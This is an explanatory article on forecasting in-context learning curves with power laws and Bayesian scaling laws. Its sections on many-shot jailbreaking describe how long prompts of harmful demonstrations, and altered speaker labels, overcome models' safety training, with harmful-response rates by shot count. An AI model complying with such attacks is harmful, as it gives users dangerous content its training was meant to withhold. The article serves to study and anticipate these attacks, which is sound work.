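# Predicting in-context learning curves without circuits: power laws and Bayesian models

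## What an in-context learning curve is and two ways to predict it

In-context learning (ICL) is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text (the prompt) and computes a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the weights, which are the network's internal numbers, and they stay fixed afterwards. If a model answers differently after ten worked examples than after none, the difference comes entirely from the prompt.

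A shot is one example in the prompt, usually a question with its answer, and n is the number of shots. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), or as many examples as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, which GPT-3 had to answer from memory, it got 64.3% right with zero shots, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with few. An ICL curve plots a measure of behaviour against n, and these three scores make a crude one. The first example added 3.7 percentage points, and the later ones together added 3.2.

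The curve looks different when the examples call for something the model would rarely do unprompted. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, had models label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but shuffled the meanings of the three labels, so models could learn the new scheme only from the examples in the prompt. On such tasks, the probability of the answer that fits the examples starts low and barely changes at first, then climbs steeply, usually around the 50% mark, and levels off.

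Some in-context learning curves fall as examples are added. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compares five models on one task by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Two examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.34 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.27, and more examples recovered only part of that loss. Llama 4 Scout scored lower with examples than without them at every number tested.

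### Probabilities and nats

Most work on predicting ICL curves plots the negative log-likelihood (NLL) instead of accuracy. NLL is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to a specified answer, measured in nats, so a lower NLL means a more likely answer. The probability is e raised to the power of minus the NLL, so 4 nats is about 2%, 0.25 nats is about 78%, and 0 nats is 100%. Halving any probability adds 0.69 nats.

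As an example of the conversion, suppose the NLL of an answer is 4 nats after one shot and halves each time the number of shots quadruples.

| Shots (n) | NLL (nats) | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 14% |
| 16 | 1 | 37% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% |

The logarithm is useful at low probabilities, where it shows changes that sampling can miss. When the NLL falls by a third, from 6 nats to 4, the probability of the answer rises from about 0.25% to about 2%. Somebody who drew fifty responses from the model each time would probably not see the answer before the change and would perhaps see it once after, and might well conclude that nothing had happened.

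Converting NLL to a probability is exact for a single answer, but researchers usually average NLL over many questions, and that average does not convert to the average probability. If one question has an NLL of 4 nats and another has 0.25, the mean NLL is 2.125, which converts to 12%, while the mean of the two probabilities is 40%. An averaged NLL curve can therefore make a behaviour look rarer than it is if the model produces it readily on some questions and almost never on others.

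### Why anyone wants the forecast

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that puts many demonstrations of undesirable behaviour into one long prompt, so that the model goes along with a request it was trained to refuse. Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law in the number of demonstrations, up to hundreds of them. The attack became practical as models began to accept longer prompts. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models could take in about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and about a year later some could take in a million.

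A developer would like to know n, the number of shots at which a suppressed behaviour comes back. A refusal at five shots is weak evidence that the model will refuse at five hundred. When Anthropic fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to refuse such prompts, the harmful answers still appeared after more shots, so a test that stopped at the old threshold would have made the fine-tuning look successful. Long prompts also cost more to run, and the next model may accept longer ones than anybody has tested.

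Forecasting the curve is also useful outside safety. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) lists deciding whether to pay for many-shot prompting after trying only a few shots, and estimating how much fine-tuning it takes to suppress an unwanted behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues stress that past some threshold, where the curve is steep, a few more examples can change behaviour a great deal.

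### Starting from circuits

One way to predict an in-context learning curve is to study the network's internals. Modern language models are stacks of layers, each with many attention heads. An attention head distributes a fixed amount of weight over the current token and the tokens before it, then copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the network's running record for the current token. Llama 2 7B, a mid-sized model from 2023, has 1,024 heads. A circuit is a set of heads and other components, along with their connections, that researchers think carries out some computation.

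The induction head is the circuit that people most often connect with ICL. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat", because "sat" followed the previous "cat". It needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it came after "cat". At the second "cat", the later head attends to the token with a matching record and copies that token towards the output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because "sat" and the second "cat" initially have no information in common to match on.

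A looser version of the same mechanism, one that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, could pick up a pattern of questions and answers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such heads account for most ICL in large models. They tracked 34 models during training and disabled heads more than 50,000 times. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and mainly correlational for large models. They also used "in-context learning" in a different sense, to mean how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

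This difference in meaning affects which attention heads appear to matter. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, replacing a head's output with its average to remove information about the particular prompt. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. On the measure that compares the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models.

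Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale. All three trained on the same text in the same order, but two reuse layers, either by copying them during training or by running the same block twice. At larger ablation sizes, those two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. The list of important heads therefore depends on the measure of ICL and on how the developer built the network.

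Even if the list of heads were settled, it would not give a probability. Yin and Steinhardt put ten examples in every few-shot prompt, so they rank the heads only at n = 10. A head's effect on the output also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The network's final step gives every candidate token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. With two candidates, Yes and No, only the gap between their scores matters. If a head adds 2 to the score of Yes when the other components have left Yes 4 behind, the probability of Yes rises from 2% to 12%. If they have left the two level, the same addition raises it from 50% to 88%. Forecasting the probability at n shots therefore requires the size of each head's contribution as a function of n, the starting gap, and how the contributions combine. Researchers have derived curves from simplified attention heads by assuming values for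 these things, which is different from finding a circuit in a trained model.

Current methods for finding circuits also leave room for doubt about the list. Researchers grade a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it preserves the model's output when they replace everything outside it. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019, has to pick the right one of two names to finish a sentence. The circuits matched the model's choice on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Restoring some omitted heads to the best-known circuit raised its match on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, so the gap is partly due to what the original search left out. The task is tiny and has no ICL curve, but a circuit that reproduces the model's usual answer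 may also be a poor guide to behaviour that training has suppressed, since the model seldom shows it.

Two other results support this. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equally large circuits on four language-model tasks. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better faithfulness score. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one widely used search method returns markedly different circuits when researchers only paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour. Part of the problem may be that networks produce many behaviours through several redundant pathways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this as a reason it is often hard to show that a circuit is strictly necessary and sufficient for its supposed function.

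### Starting from behaviour

The other way to predict the curve is to fit a phenomenological model, a formula that describes behaviour without any claim about the network's internal parts, such as its attention heads. Researchers run the language model at several values of n and record the probability of the specified answer each time. They pick a formula with a few adjustable parameters, tune these until the formula passes close to the recorded points, and then use it to predict the probability at an n they have not tried. This requires only the language model's output probabilities.

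The two most common kinds of formula are power laws and Bayesian models. In a power law, the NLL shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of shots doubles, sometimes towards a floor. In a Bayesian model, each shot counts as evidence about which task or persona the prompt calls for. Arora and colleagues, who proposed one of the Bayesian formulas, say they aim to explain behaviour "without reference to model internals". They decline to conclude that language models are Bayesian learners, because formulas with no Bayesian content fitted about as well. That caution seems right for this whole family of models, since a close fit is evidence about the shape of the curve, and several different mechanisms could produce the same shape.

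### Four tests of a forecast

How far to trust a formula depends on what it has had to predict. The easiest test is fit, which measures how close the formula passes to the points that set its parameters. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to the curves of seven Gemma and Llama models released in 2024, and most of the differences in error between the formulas were not statistically significant. A formula that fits badly would be useless, but a good fit gives little reason to trust one formula over another.

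Extrapolation predicts the curve at more shots than the fit included, which is what a developer worried about long prompts needs. A second curve could pass through the same two points as the invented curve above, 4 nats at one shot and 2 nats at four shots, but flatten towards a floor of 1 nat, with the distance to the floor shrinking threefold for every fourfold increase in n. Those two points can't distinguish the curves, but at 256 shots the first gives a probability of 78% and the second gives 35%. To test extrapolation, Arora and colleagues took small models that they had trained on synthetic data, fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points on a curve, and scored it on the remaining 95%. One of the formulas that fitted the full curves most closely was the worst at extrapolating.

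Transfer means applying a formula, or ideally its parameter values, to another task or model. This may be difficult. Brown and colleagues saw steeper curves in larger models when the task was to remove stray symbols from words. In the five-model comparison from 2026, curves moved in opposite directions on the same task. Even size and training data don't fully determine the curve. Kapl and colleagues grew a model by copying layers, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its lead over its ordinary counterpart grew as they added examples, reaching about 7% at eight shots.

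The hardest test is predicting how the curve will move when somebody changes the model, for example by fine-tuning or by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a four-parameter formula to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under various numbers of shots and steering strengths, then predicted its behaviour at strengths they had held back. Predictions and measurements correlated at 0.98. That is a good result, but the formula describes behaviour averaged over many prompts, and most of the held-back strengths must have lain between strengths used in the fit.

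Circuit research should have an advantage on this test, since an ablation is an intervention. Kapl and colleagues ablated 9% of the heads and recorded how much the NLL rose at each position in a 4,096-token text. The increase levelled off early when they ablated function-vector heads, but kept growing when they ablated induction heads. However, they measured these curves by running the ablated models and did not predict them beforehand.

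## Power laws in the number of examples

A power law describes an in-context learning curve with three parameters:

NLL(n) = C n^(−α) + K

K is the floor, the NLL that the curve approaches as the number of shots grows. The amplitude C is the curve's height above K at one shot, where the NLL equals C + K. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the part of the NLL above K by 2^(−α), a cut of 50% when α is 1, 29% when α is 0.5 and 16% when α is 0.25.

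When K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes with slope −α and intercept log C. This is why people often call C the intercept and α the slope. When K is above zero, the curve bends and levels off.

The invented curve in the previous section is this formula with C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The table below changes one parameter at a time.

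| Change | C | α | K | NLL at 16 shots | NLL at 256 shots | Shots needed for 0.25 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 256 |
| Double the amplitude | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1,024 |
| Halve the exponent | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 65,536 |
| Add a floor | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Never |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n, which gives (C / (T − K))^(1/α) shots to reach a target NLL of T. Doubling C multiplies that number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5. Halving α squares it, so 256 shots become 65,536. A floor of K = 0.5 nats keeps the probability of a single answer below 61%, so no number of shots can raise it to 78%.

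Because 1/α is an exponent in the forecast, a small error in α can change the forecast a lot. If α is estimated at 0.5 but is actually 0.45, the behaviour appears at about 474 shots instead of the predicted 256. A 10% error in C would change the forecast by only about 20%.

### Power laws before many-shot jailbreaking

Researchers had already fitted this kind of formula to ordinary text. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 models further to handle up to 32,768 tokens. They fitted L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ to the loss (the average NLL per token), where c is the number of tokens in the text. In their notation, β is the exponent and α sets the amplitude. In the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context multiplied the loss above the floor γ by about 0.7, so β was about 0.5. Larger models had larger values of β.

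The number c counts tokens of running text, so the curve includes all the ways earlier text helps predict later text, such as through the topic, names and the author's style. It doesn't isolate how a model learns one task from examples. The loss also may not keep falling as the context grows. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models at various context lengths. Their loss on unseen text rose again past a certain length, and that length grew with the amount of training data. These models were trained on at most 750 million tokens, so the result doesn't overturn the fit for Llama 2, but it is a reason not to extend that fit far beyond 32,768 tokens.

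Liu, Boullé and colleagues came closer to testing learning from examples in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024). They generated sequences of numbers from known rules, such as random jumps between four states or a noisy version of the logistic map, a simple formula for population growth that can behave chaotically. They put up to about a thousand steps of a sequence into the prompt as plain digits, with no instructions, and compared the model's probabilities for the next value with the true ones. In a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, the difference shrank roughly as a power law in the number of steps.

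The learning curves for two of the systems, Brownian motion and the related geometric Brownian motion, departed far from a power law. In Brownian motion, a value wanders at random and never settles into a fixed range. Liu and colleagues attribute the departures to the lack of a stationary distribution, meaning a long-run spread of values that stays the same.

Liu and colleagues also ran simple learning methods on the same sequences. For the jumps between states, they used a model that only counts how often one state follows another. For the logistic map, they trained a small neural network to predict each value from the one before. Both gave loss curves similar to the language model's. A counting procedure has no attention heads, so a power law in a language model's curve is very weak evidence about which components produced it.

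### The curves for many-shot jailbreaking

Most of the evidence for power laws in the number of shots comes from the paper on many-shot jailbreaking by Anil and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested five models from 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They did not include Google DeepMind's models, which did not return the probabilities that the method needs. Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens limited the number of shots in its curve.

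The team used three kinds of test. The first had 2,000 yes/no questions for each trait it probed, such as psychopathy or narcissism. The second had requests, in four categories, that break the usage policies of the large AI companies. The third had 568 harmless questions for which the specified answer was an insult.

A language model computes each token's probability from the earlier tokens alone, so one run on a prompt of 100 questions with answers gives the probability of every answer, from the first with no examples before it to the last with 99. Anthropic added up the NLL of the tokens in each answer to get a whole curve from a single run. One such curve would be very jagged, because some answers are harder to predict than others. So the team shuffled the pairs into a long list, moved the prompt along the list one pair at a time, and averaged the curves. Most answers then count towards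 the average at 5 shots as well as at 50, so an unusually hard answer raises the curve nearly everywhere instead of making a bump in one place. This reduces noise but adds some bias, which goes away as the amount of data grows.

Because the method sums over tokens, the NLL depends heavily on the length of the answer. On the yes/no questions, the axis of Anthropic's plot runs from 10 nats down to 0.0001. On the requests that break usage policies, where answers can run to paragraphs, it runs from about 560 nats to about 400. An NLL of 400 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10^174, but only for one exact wording. At 64 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to between 14% and 37% of these requests, depending on the category. For long answers, the NLL shows whether the model is moving towards the behaviour, but it can't be converted into a rate of harmful responses.

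The NLL fell along a power law in all three kinds of test. On the psychopathy questions, the curves for all five models became straight lines on logarithmic axes once the prompt held enough shots, and all five models gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time beyond about 128 shots. Anthropic mostly describes the exponents only as larger, similar or unchanged, so readers have to estimate their rough size from the plots. The plot for the policy-breaking requests runs from 560 to 400 nats. A curve that fell across that whole range between 1 and 64 shots would have an exponent of only about 0.08 if it had no floor. The exponents for the yes/no questions are probably much larger, since that plot covers five powers of ten.

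Some of that difference may come from the floor. Even a model that was certain to comply could word a long answer in many ways, so the NLL of one specified wording can never get close to zero. This problem doesn't affect yes/no answers. Fitting a straight line to a curve with a high floor makes the exponent look smaller than it is, so comparing exponents between tests with short and long answers is risky.

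Anthropic also measured the attack by sampling responses and having a classifier judge whether each was harmful. These are the percentages of harmful responses from Claude 2.0 on the policy-breaking requests:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
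| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Between 1 and 8 shots the percentages barely changed, although the NLL of the specified answers was already falling. The percentages were still rising at the longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens. Insults came much sooner, appearing in half the responses after about 8 shots, but took 256 shots to pass 90%.

Part of the team independently repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests. The best of the other attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model through its public interface alone reached 2%. This confirms that the attack works, but it doesn't test the power law, because it compares success rates and not the shape of the curve.

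### Similar curves on harmless tasks

Anthropic found that the NLL of the specified answer also followed power laws in the number of shots on six sets of questions unrelated to harm. These were LogiQA (logical reasoning), TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what a word in a sentence refers to), TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA, and CREAK (commonsense claims about particular people and things).

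Anthropic takes this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanisms as ordinary ICL. If so, it would be hard to block the attack without also making the model worse at learning from examples. The paper's toy model of an attention head also yields power laws, but the team left testing it for future work.

The argument from similar shapes is fairly weak, however. Liu and colleagues got such curves from a counting procedure, so two behaviours can follow power laws for unrelated reasons. The comparison may also involve two different models. According to the paper's appendix, Anthropic ran the harmless tasks on the base model for Claude 2.0, but Anthropic's shorter summary gives the model as Claude 2.0. If the appendix is right, the harmless curves, unlike the jailbreak curves, come from a model without the training that the attack overcomes.

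### What moves the intercept and what moves the slope

If the exponent stays the same when the prompt changes, a forecaster can measure it once and reuse it. Anthropic tested this on the insults with three changes to the labels that mark who is speaking in the prompt. The changes shifted the intercept considerably but left the slope about the same, so the curves were roughly parallel lines on logarithmic axes. The altered labels seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used only the usual ones.

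Parallel lines mean that changing the format multiplies the number of shots needed by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, a format that lowers C by 10% cuts the shots needed for any target by 19%, whether the target takes 10 shots or 1,000. A monitoring system that forced an attacker into a less effective format would therefore multiply the necessary prompt length by some constant, but it would not stop an attacker who could use a long enough prompt.

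The topic of the request also seemed to have little effect on the slope. Anthropic noted that the exponents were similar across the four categories of policy-breaking requests, despite large differences in content.

Anthropic fitted power laws to models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all of which it had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability, and on many tasks they had larger exponents. Xiong and colleagues also found larger exponents in larger models on ordinary text. Even a modest increase in the exponent would matter, since with C = 4 and no floor, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the shots needed to reach 0.25 nats from 256 to about 102.

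### The bounded power law

The plain power law fails at n = 0, where the term C n^(−α) is infinite. This would mean that the model gives the answer a probability of exactly zero without examples, but real models always give it some probability. The intercept strictly gives the value at one shot, although Anthropic describes it as a measure of the zero-shot likelihood.

In an appendix, Anthropic proposes a bounded power law, which adds a fourth parameter, n_c:

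NLL(n) = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

At zero shots this equals C + K. The curve is nearly flat while n is much smaller than n_c, and approaches an ordinary power law with the same exponent once n is much larger. So n_c is roughly the number of shots needed before the curve starts to follow that power law. C is now the curve's height above the floor at zero shots, so its value is not comparable with the C of a plain power law.

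An invented curve with C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 0 and n_c = 15 shows how much this matters for a forecast. Its NLL is 4 at zero shots, 3.87 at one shot, 3.55 at four shots and 0.97 at 240. A plain power law drawn through only the one-shot and four-shot points has an exponent of 0.06 and predicts 2.76 nats at 240 shots. That is a probability of 6%, while the true probability is 38%. Extending the straight line from very long prompts back to one shot gives 15.5 nats, about four times too high.

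Anthropic fitted the bounded law to the psychopathy questions for models of four sizes, from an older family than Claude 2.0. The law fitted the curves well even at small n, though the team acknowledges that the extra parameter alone could explain this. A law with four parameters will usually fit a smooth curve more closely than one with three, whatever process produced the curve.

Anthropic supported the plain power law by arguing that power laws appear throughout language models, especially during training, and that simple attention mechanisms could produce one. Arora and colleagues point out that it gave no theoretical justification for the bounded version. Yet when they fitted real models, formulas that level off at both ends did better than the plain power law. This counts against the theory behind the plain law more than against the bounded law, which only has to describe the curve.

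### Shots and model size together

Anthropic goes one step further with a double scaling law, which covers models of different sizes in a single formula. N is the number of parameters in the model:

NLL(n, N) = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The term in n is the bounded power law without its floor. The term in N replaces the floor and shrinks as the model gets larger. This law describes all model sizes with six parameters, whereas fitting the bounded law separately to four models takes sixteen, so a good fit is stronger evidence here than it is for the bounded law alone. Anthropic reports an accurate fit on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the same older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters.

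The formula can also be used to calculate how many more shots a small model needs to match a large one. For simplicity, suppose the term with n is 4/√n in both models, and the floor is 2 nats in the small model and 0.5 nats in the large one. To reach an NLL of 2.5 nats, the small model needs 64 shots and the large model needs 4. To reach 1 nat, the large model needs 64 shots, and the small model can't reach it with any number of shots. Anthropic plotted such trade-offs as lines of equal NLL, with model size on one axis and shots on the other.

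In the double scaling law, the exponent α_n is the same for models of every size. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that larger models have larger exponents. The floors may explain part of the conflict. If we ignore the floors in the example above and draw straight lines on a log-log plot from 1 shot to 64, the small model's NLL falls from 6 to 2.5, an exponent of 0.21, and the large model's falls from 4.5 to 1, an exponent of 0.36. The large model seems to learn faster, although both curves have a true exponent of 0.5. Anthropic's formula for the Claude 2.0 family does include a floor, so the floors can't fully explain the conflict unless the fits estimated them badly, which is easy to do when the curves are still falling at the last measured point. The two results also come from different families of models.

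Anthropic acknowledges that the double scaling law doesn't seem to hold for the psychopathy questions. The bounded law did fit that data set when each model size had its own parameters, so the problem is requiring all sizes to share one curve shape. The exponent may grow with model size on these questions. This failure matters because the psychopathy questions are the paper's main safety test. A developer could not safely use the law to predict from small models how many shots would bring out a suppressed trait in a large one.

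The formula also implies that a large enough model with enough examples would predict every answer with certainty, because both parts shrink to zero as n and N grow. That might be true of a yes/no question, but it seems unlikely for GSM8K, where the specified answers had NLLs of roughly 70 to 170 nats and a correct solution can be worded in many ways. The law may describe the sizes that Anthropic tested and still be wrong far outside them.

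### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some later work takes the power law as established instead of fitting it again. Bigelow and colleagues, for example, derive from it how evidence from examples should add up, which leads to the Bayesian models in the next sections.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) is closer to the double scaling law. It models task performance as a joint function of context length and training compute, fitted to 12 Llama 2 models. On arithmetic reasoning, the function's average error was 0.010. The first few examples helped a lot and later ones added little. The models made better use of extra examples in arithmetic than in commonsense reasoning or translation, so the number of examples worth including depended on the task. The function predicts task scores rather than NLL, and the Llama 2 models date from 2023.

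*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on a different kind of task, predicting the output of an unfamiliar mathematical function from example inputs and outputs. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did appreciably better than one with 8 billion, but the difference between 14 and 32 billion was not significant. The paper interprets this as a sign of a logarithmic law in model size, though three sizes are far too few to tell a logarithm from a power law with a floor, or from a plain plateau. The result does suggest that, on some tasks, increasing model size can eventually stop improving how well models learn from examples.

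The fits to NLL described so far use models from 2024 or earlier, and Anthropic's fits use models from 2023 or earlier. An exponent fitted to Claude 2.0 may not apply to a model from 2026, so forecasting a newer model's performance requires measuring its curve again.

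## The Bayesian scaling law

A power law describes the fall in NLL but doesn't explain it. The Bayesian scaling law derives the fall by treating each shot as evidence about the task. Its parameters represent quantities a developer might care about, such as a task's prior probability.

### Guessing the task from the examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits as the first Bayesian account of ICL. They argued that a model must learn this kind of guessing to predict ordinary text. A Wikipedia biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that recognises a biography early can predict the rest of it better. The concept is the hidden property that a document's sentences share, such as being a biography.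 If a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". On this account, the two examples are enough to show that the prompt pairs names with nationalities.

The inference follows Bayes' theorem. Each concept starts with a prior, its probability before any text. Its posterior, the probability after the text so far, is the prior multiplied by the probability of that text under the concept, rescaled so that the posteriors of all concepts add up to 1. The prediction for the next word is the average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the posteriors.

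A prompt full of examples is unlike the documents a model trains on, though, since biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still work for text from hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM is a random text generator that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each one. In their set-up, the concept determines the probability of each move. They divided the prompt's probability under a wrong concept by its probability under the right one. After n examples this ratio is exp(n r), where r is the average change in its logarithm per example. If r settles at a negative number, the ratio shrinks to zero and only the right concept is left. That happens when each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural join before it destroys. Longer examples help because they carry more information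 but still need only one join each.

The proof assumes that the language model has learned its training text perfectly and that this text included the prompt's concept. To test the idea in actual networks, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic data set of about 10 million tokens from five HMMs, and trained small GPT-2-style models on it. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. When the training text had only one concept, accuracy did not rise with more examples, and the models failed on prompts from concepts missing from the training text. LSTMs, an older type of network with no attention heads, did better than transformers. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, an LSTM got 96% of the answers right and the best transformer got 85%. So this kind of ICL doesn't require attention heads, at least on text from HMMs, which may suit LSTMs especially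 well.

### From Bayes' theorem to a curve

Xie and colleagues proved what limit the curve approaches, but they gave no formula for the curve itself. Arora and colleagues derived one by simplifying the problem. Suppose there are M possible tasks, and task m has prior probability ρ_m. Every example in the prompt is the same single symbol, and task m gives that symbol probability P_m.

1. The probability of all n examples under task m is P_m multiplied by itself n times, or P_m^n. This is the likelihood.
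2. The posterior of task m is ρ_m P_m^n, divided by the sum of the same product over all M tasks.
3. The probability of the next example is the average of the P_m, weighted by the posteriors. This equals the sum of ρ_m P_m^(n+1) over all tasks, divided by the sum of ρ_m P_m^n.

In an invented example, a model answers yes/no questions about a personality trait, and only two tasks are possible. It can answer as a persona with the trait, which gives the trait's answer 90% of the time, or as it usually does, which gives that answer 10% of the time. If the trait persona has a prior of 0.001, the odds on it are 1 to 999. Each example of the trait's answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. After three examples the odds are 729 to 999, a posterior of 42%, and after four they are 6,561 to 999, a posterior of 87%.

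The second step is only an approximation because real examples differ. Each prompt would give its own posterior, and the average of those posteriors isn't the posterior that the average example would give. Arora and colleagues defend the simplification by pointing out that power laws for average behaviour also treat all examples alike. That is fair, but unlike a power law, the Bayesian law describes what each example does.

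The full law also has too many parameters. To model the curves for M tasks, it needs the probability that each task gives to examples of every task, which is M² numbers, plus M priors. For five tasks, that makes 30. The curves show only five of these fairly directly, as the level where each task's own curve flattens out. A fitting routine can set the other probabilities to almost anything that makes the curve pass through the points. Arora and colleagues therefore tied the probabilities together, so that each task gives one probability to its own examples and a second to the examples of all other tasks. This leaves 3M parameters, or 15 for five tasks, about as many as five power laws need. The untied law fitted complete curves slightly better but forecast much worse.

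### What one example is worth

The trait persona in the invented example takes over after four examples, much faster than most real models change. One reason could be that a real example has many tokens, some uninformative. Arora and colleagues allow for this with the ICL efficiency κ, which multiplies n in the exponents. If κ is 0.2, five examples count as much as one example in the derivation. If κ is above 1, each example counts for more than one.

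The fitted κ varies widely across tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (2024), it was 1.54 on the logic questions in LogiQA, 0.22 on the commonsense claims in CREAK and 0.035 on harmful requests based on HarmBench. At 0.035, about 29 examples have the effect of one example at κ = 1. Forecasting therefore requires a new κ for each task, much as a power law requires a new exponent.

With κ included, and with all rival tasks lumped into one, the law takes its two-task form:

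p(n) = [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(κn+1) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(κn+1)] / [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(κn) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(κn)]

Here p(n) is the probability of the specified answer after n shots. The task in the examples has prior ρ⁺ and gives the answer probability P⁺. The rival task has prior ρ⁻ = 1 − ρ⁺ and gives that answer probability P⁻. The extra 1 in the numerator's exponents comes from the answer being predicted, which κ doesn't multiply because it isn't evidence yet. Treating several rivals as one is exact only when they all give the answer the same probability.

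### The turning point

The formula is easier to read as a weighted average. If w is the posterior of the demonstrated task, then p(n) = w P⁺ + (1 − w) P⁻, and the odds on that task are

w / (1 − w) = (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) (P⁺/P⁻)^(κn)

At zero shots these are the prior odds, and every shot multiplies them by the same factor. The turning point n* is the number of shots at which the odds are even. Setting the right-hand side to 1 and taking logarithms gives

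n* = ln(ρ⁻/ρ⁺) / (κ ln(P⁺/P⁻))

The numerator is the log prior odds in favor of the rival, and the denominator is the evidence from each shot, both in nats. At n*, the probability of the answer is halfway between P⁻ and P⁺.

With P⁺ = 0.9, P⁻ = 0.1 and κ = 0.2, each shot provides 0.2 × ln 9, or about 0.44 nats of evidence. With a prior of 0.001, the rival starts 6.91 nats ahead, so the turning point comes at about 16 shots. Lowering the prior to 0.0001 increases that lead to 9.21 nats and moves the turning point to about 21 shots.

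| Shots (n) | Posterior, prior 0.001 | Probability of the answer | Posterior, prior 0.0001 | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 11% | 0.09% | 10% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 16% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 15 | 42% | 44% | 6.8% | 15% |
| 20 | 87% | 79% | 40% | 42% |
| 25 | 98% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 90% | 98% | 89% |

Both curves start flat, climb steeply and then level off. The posterior is already growing ninefold every five shots during the flat start. A test at five shots would show an 11% chance of the answer, barely above the 10% at zero shots, but 15 more shots would raise it to 79%.

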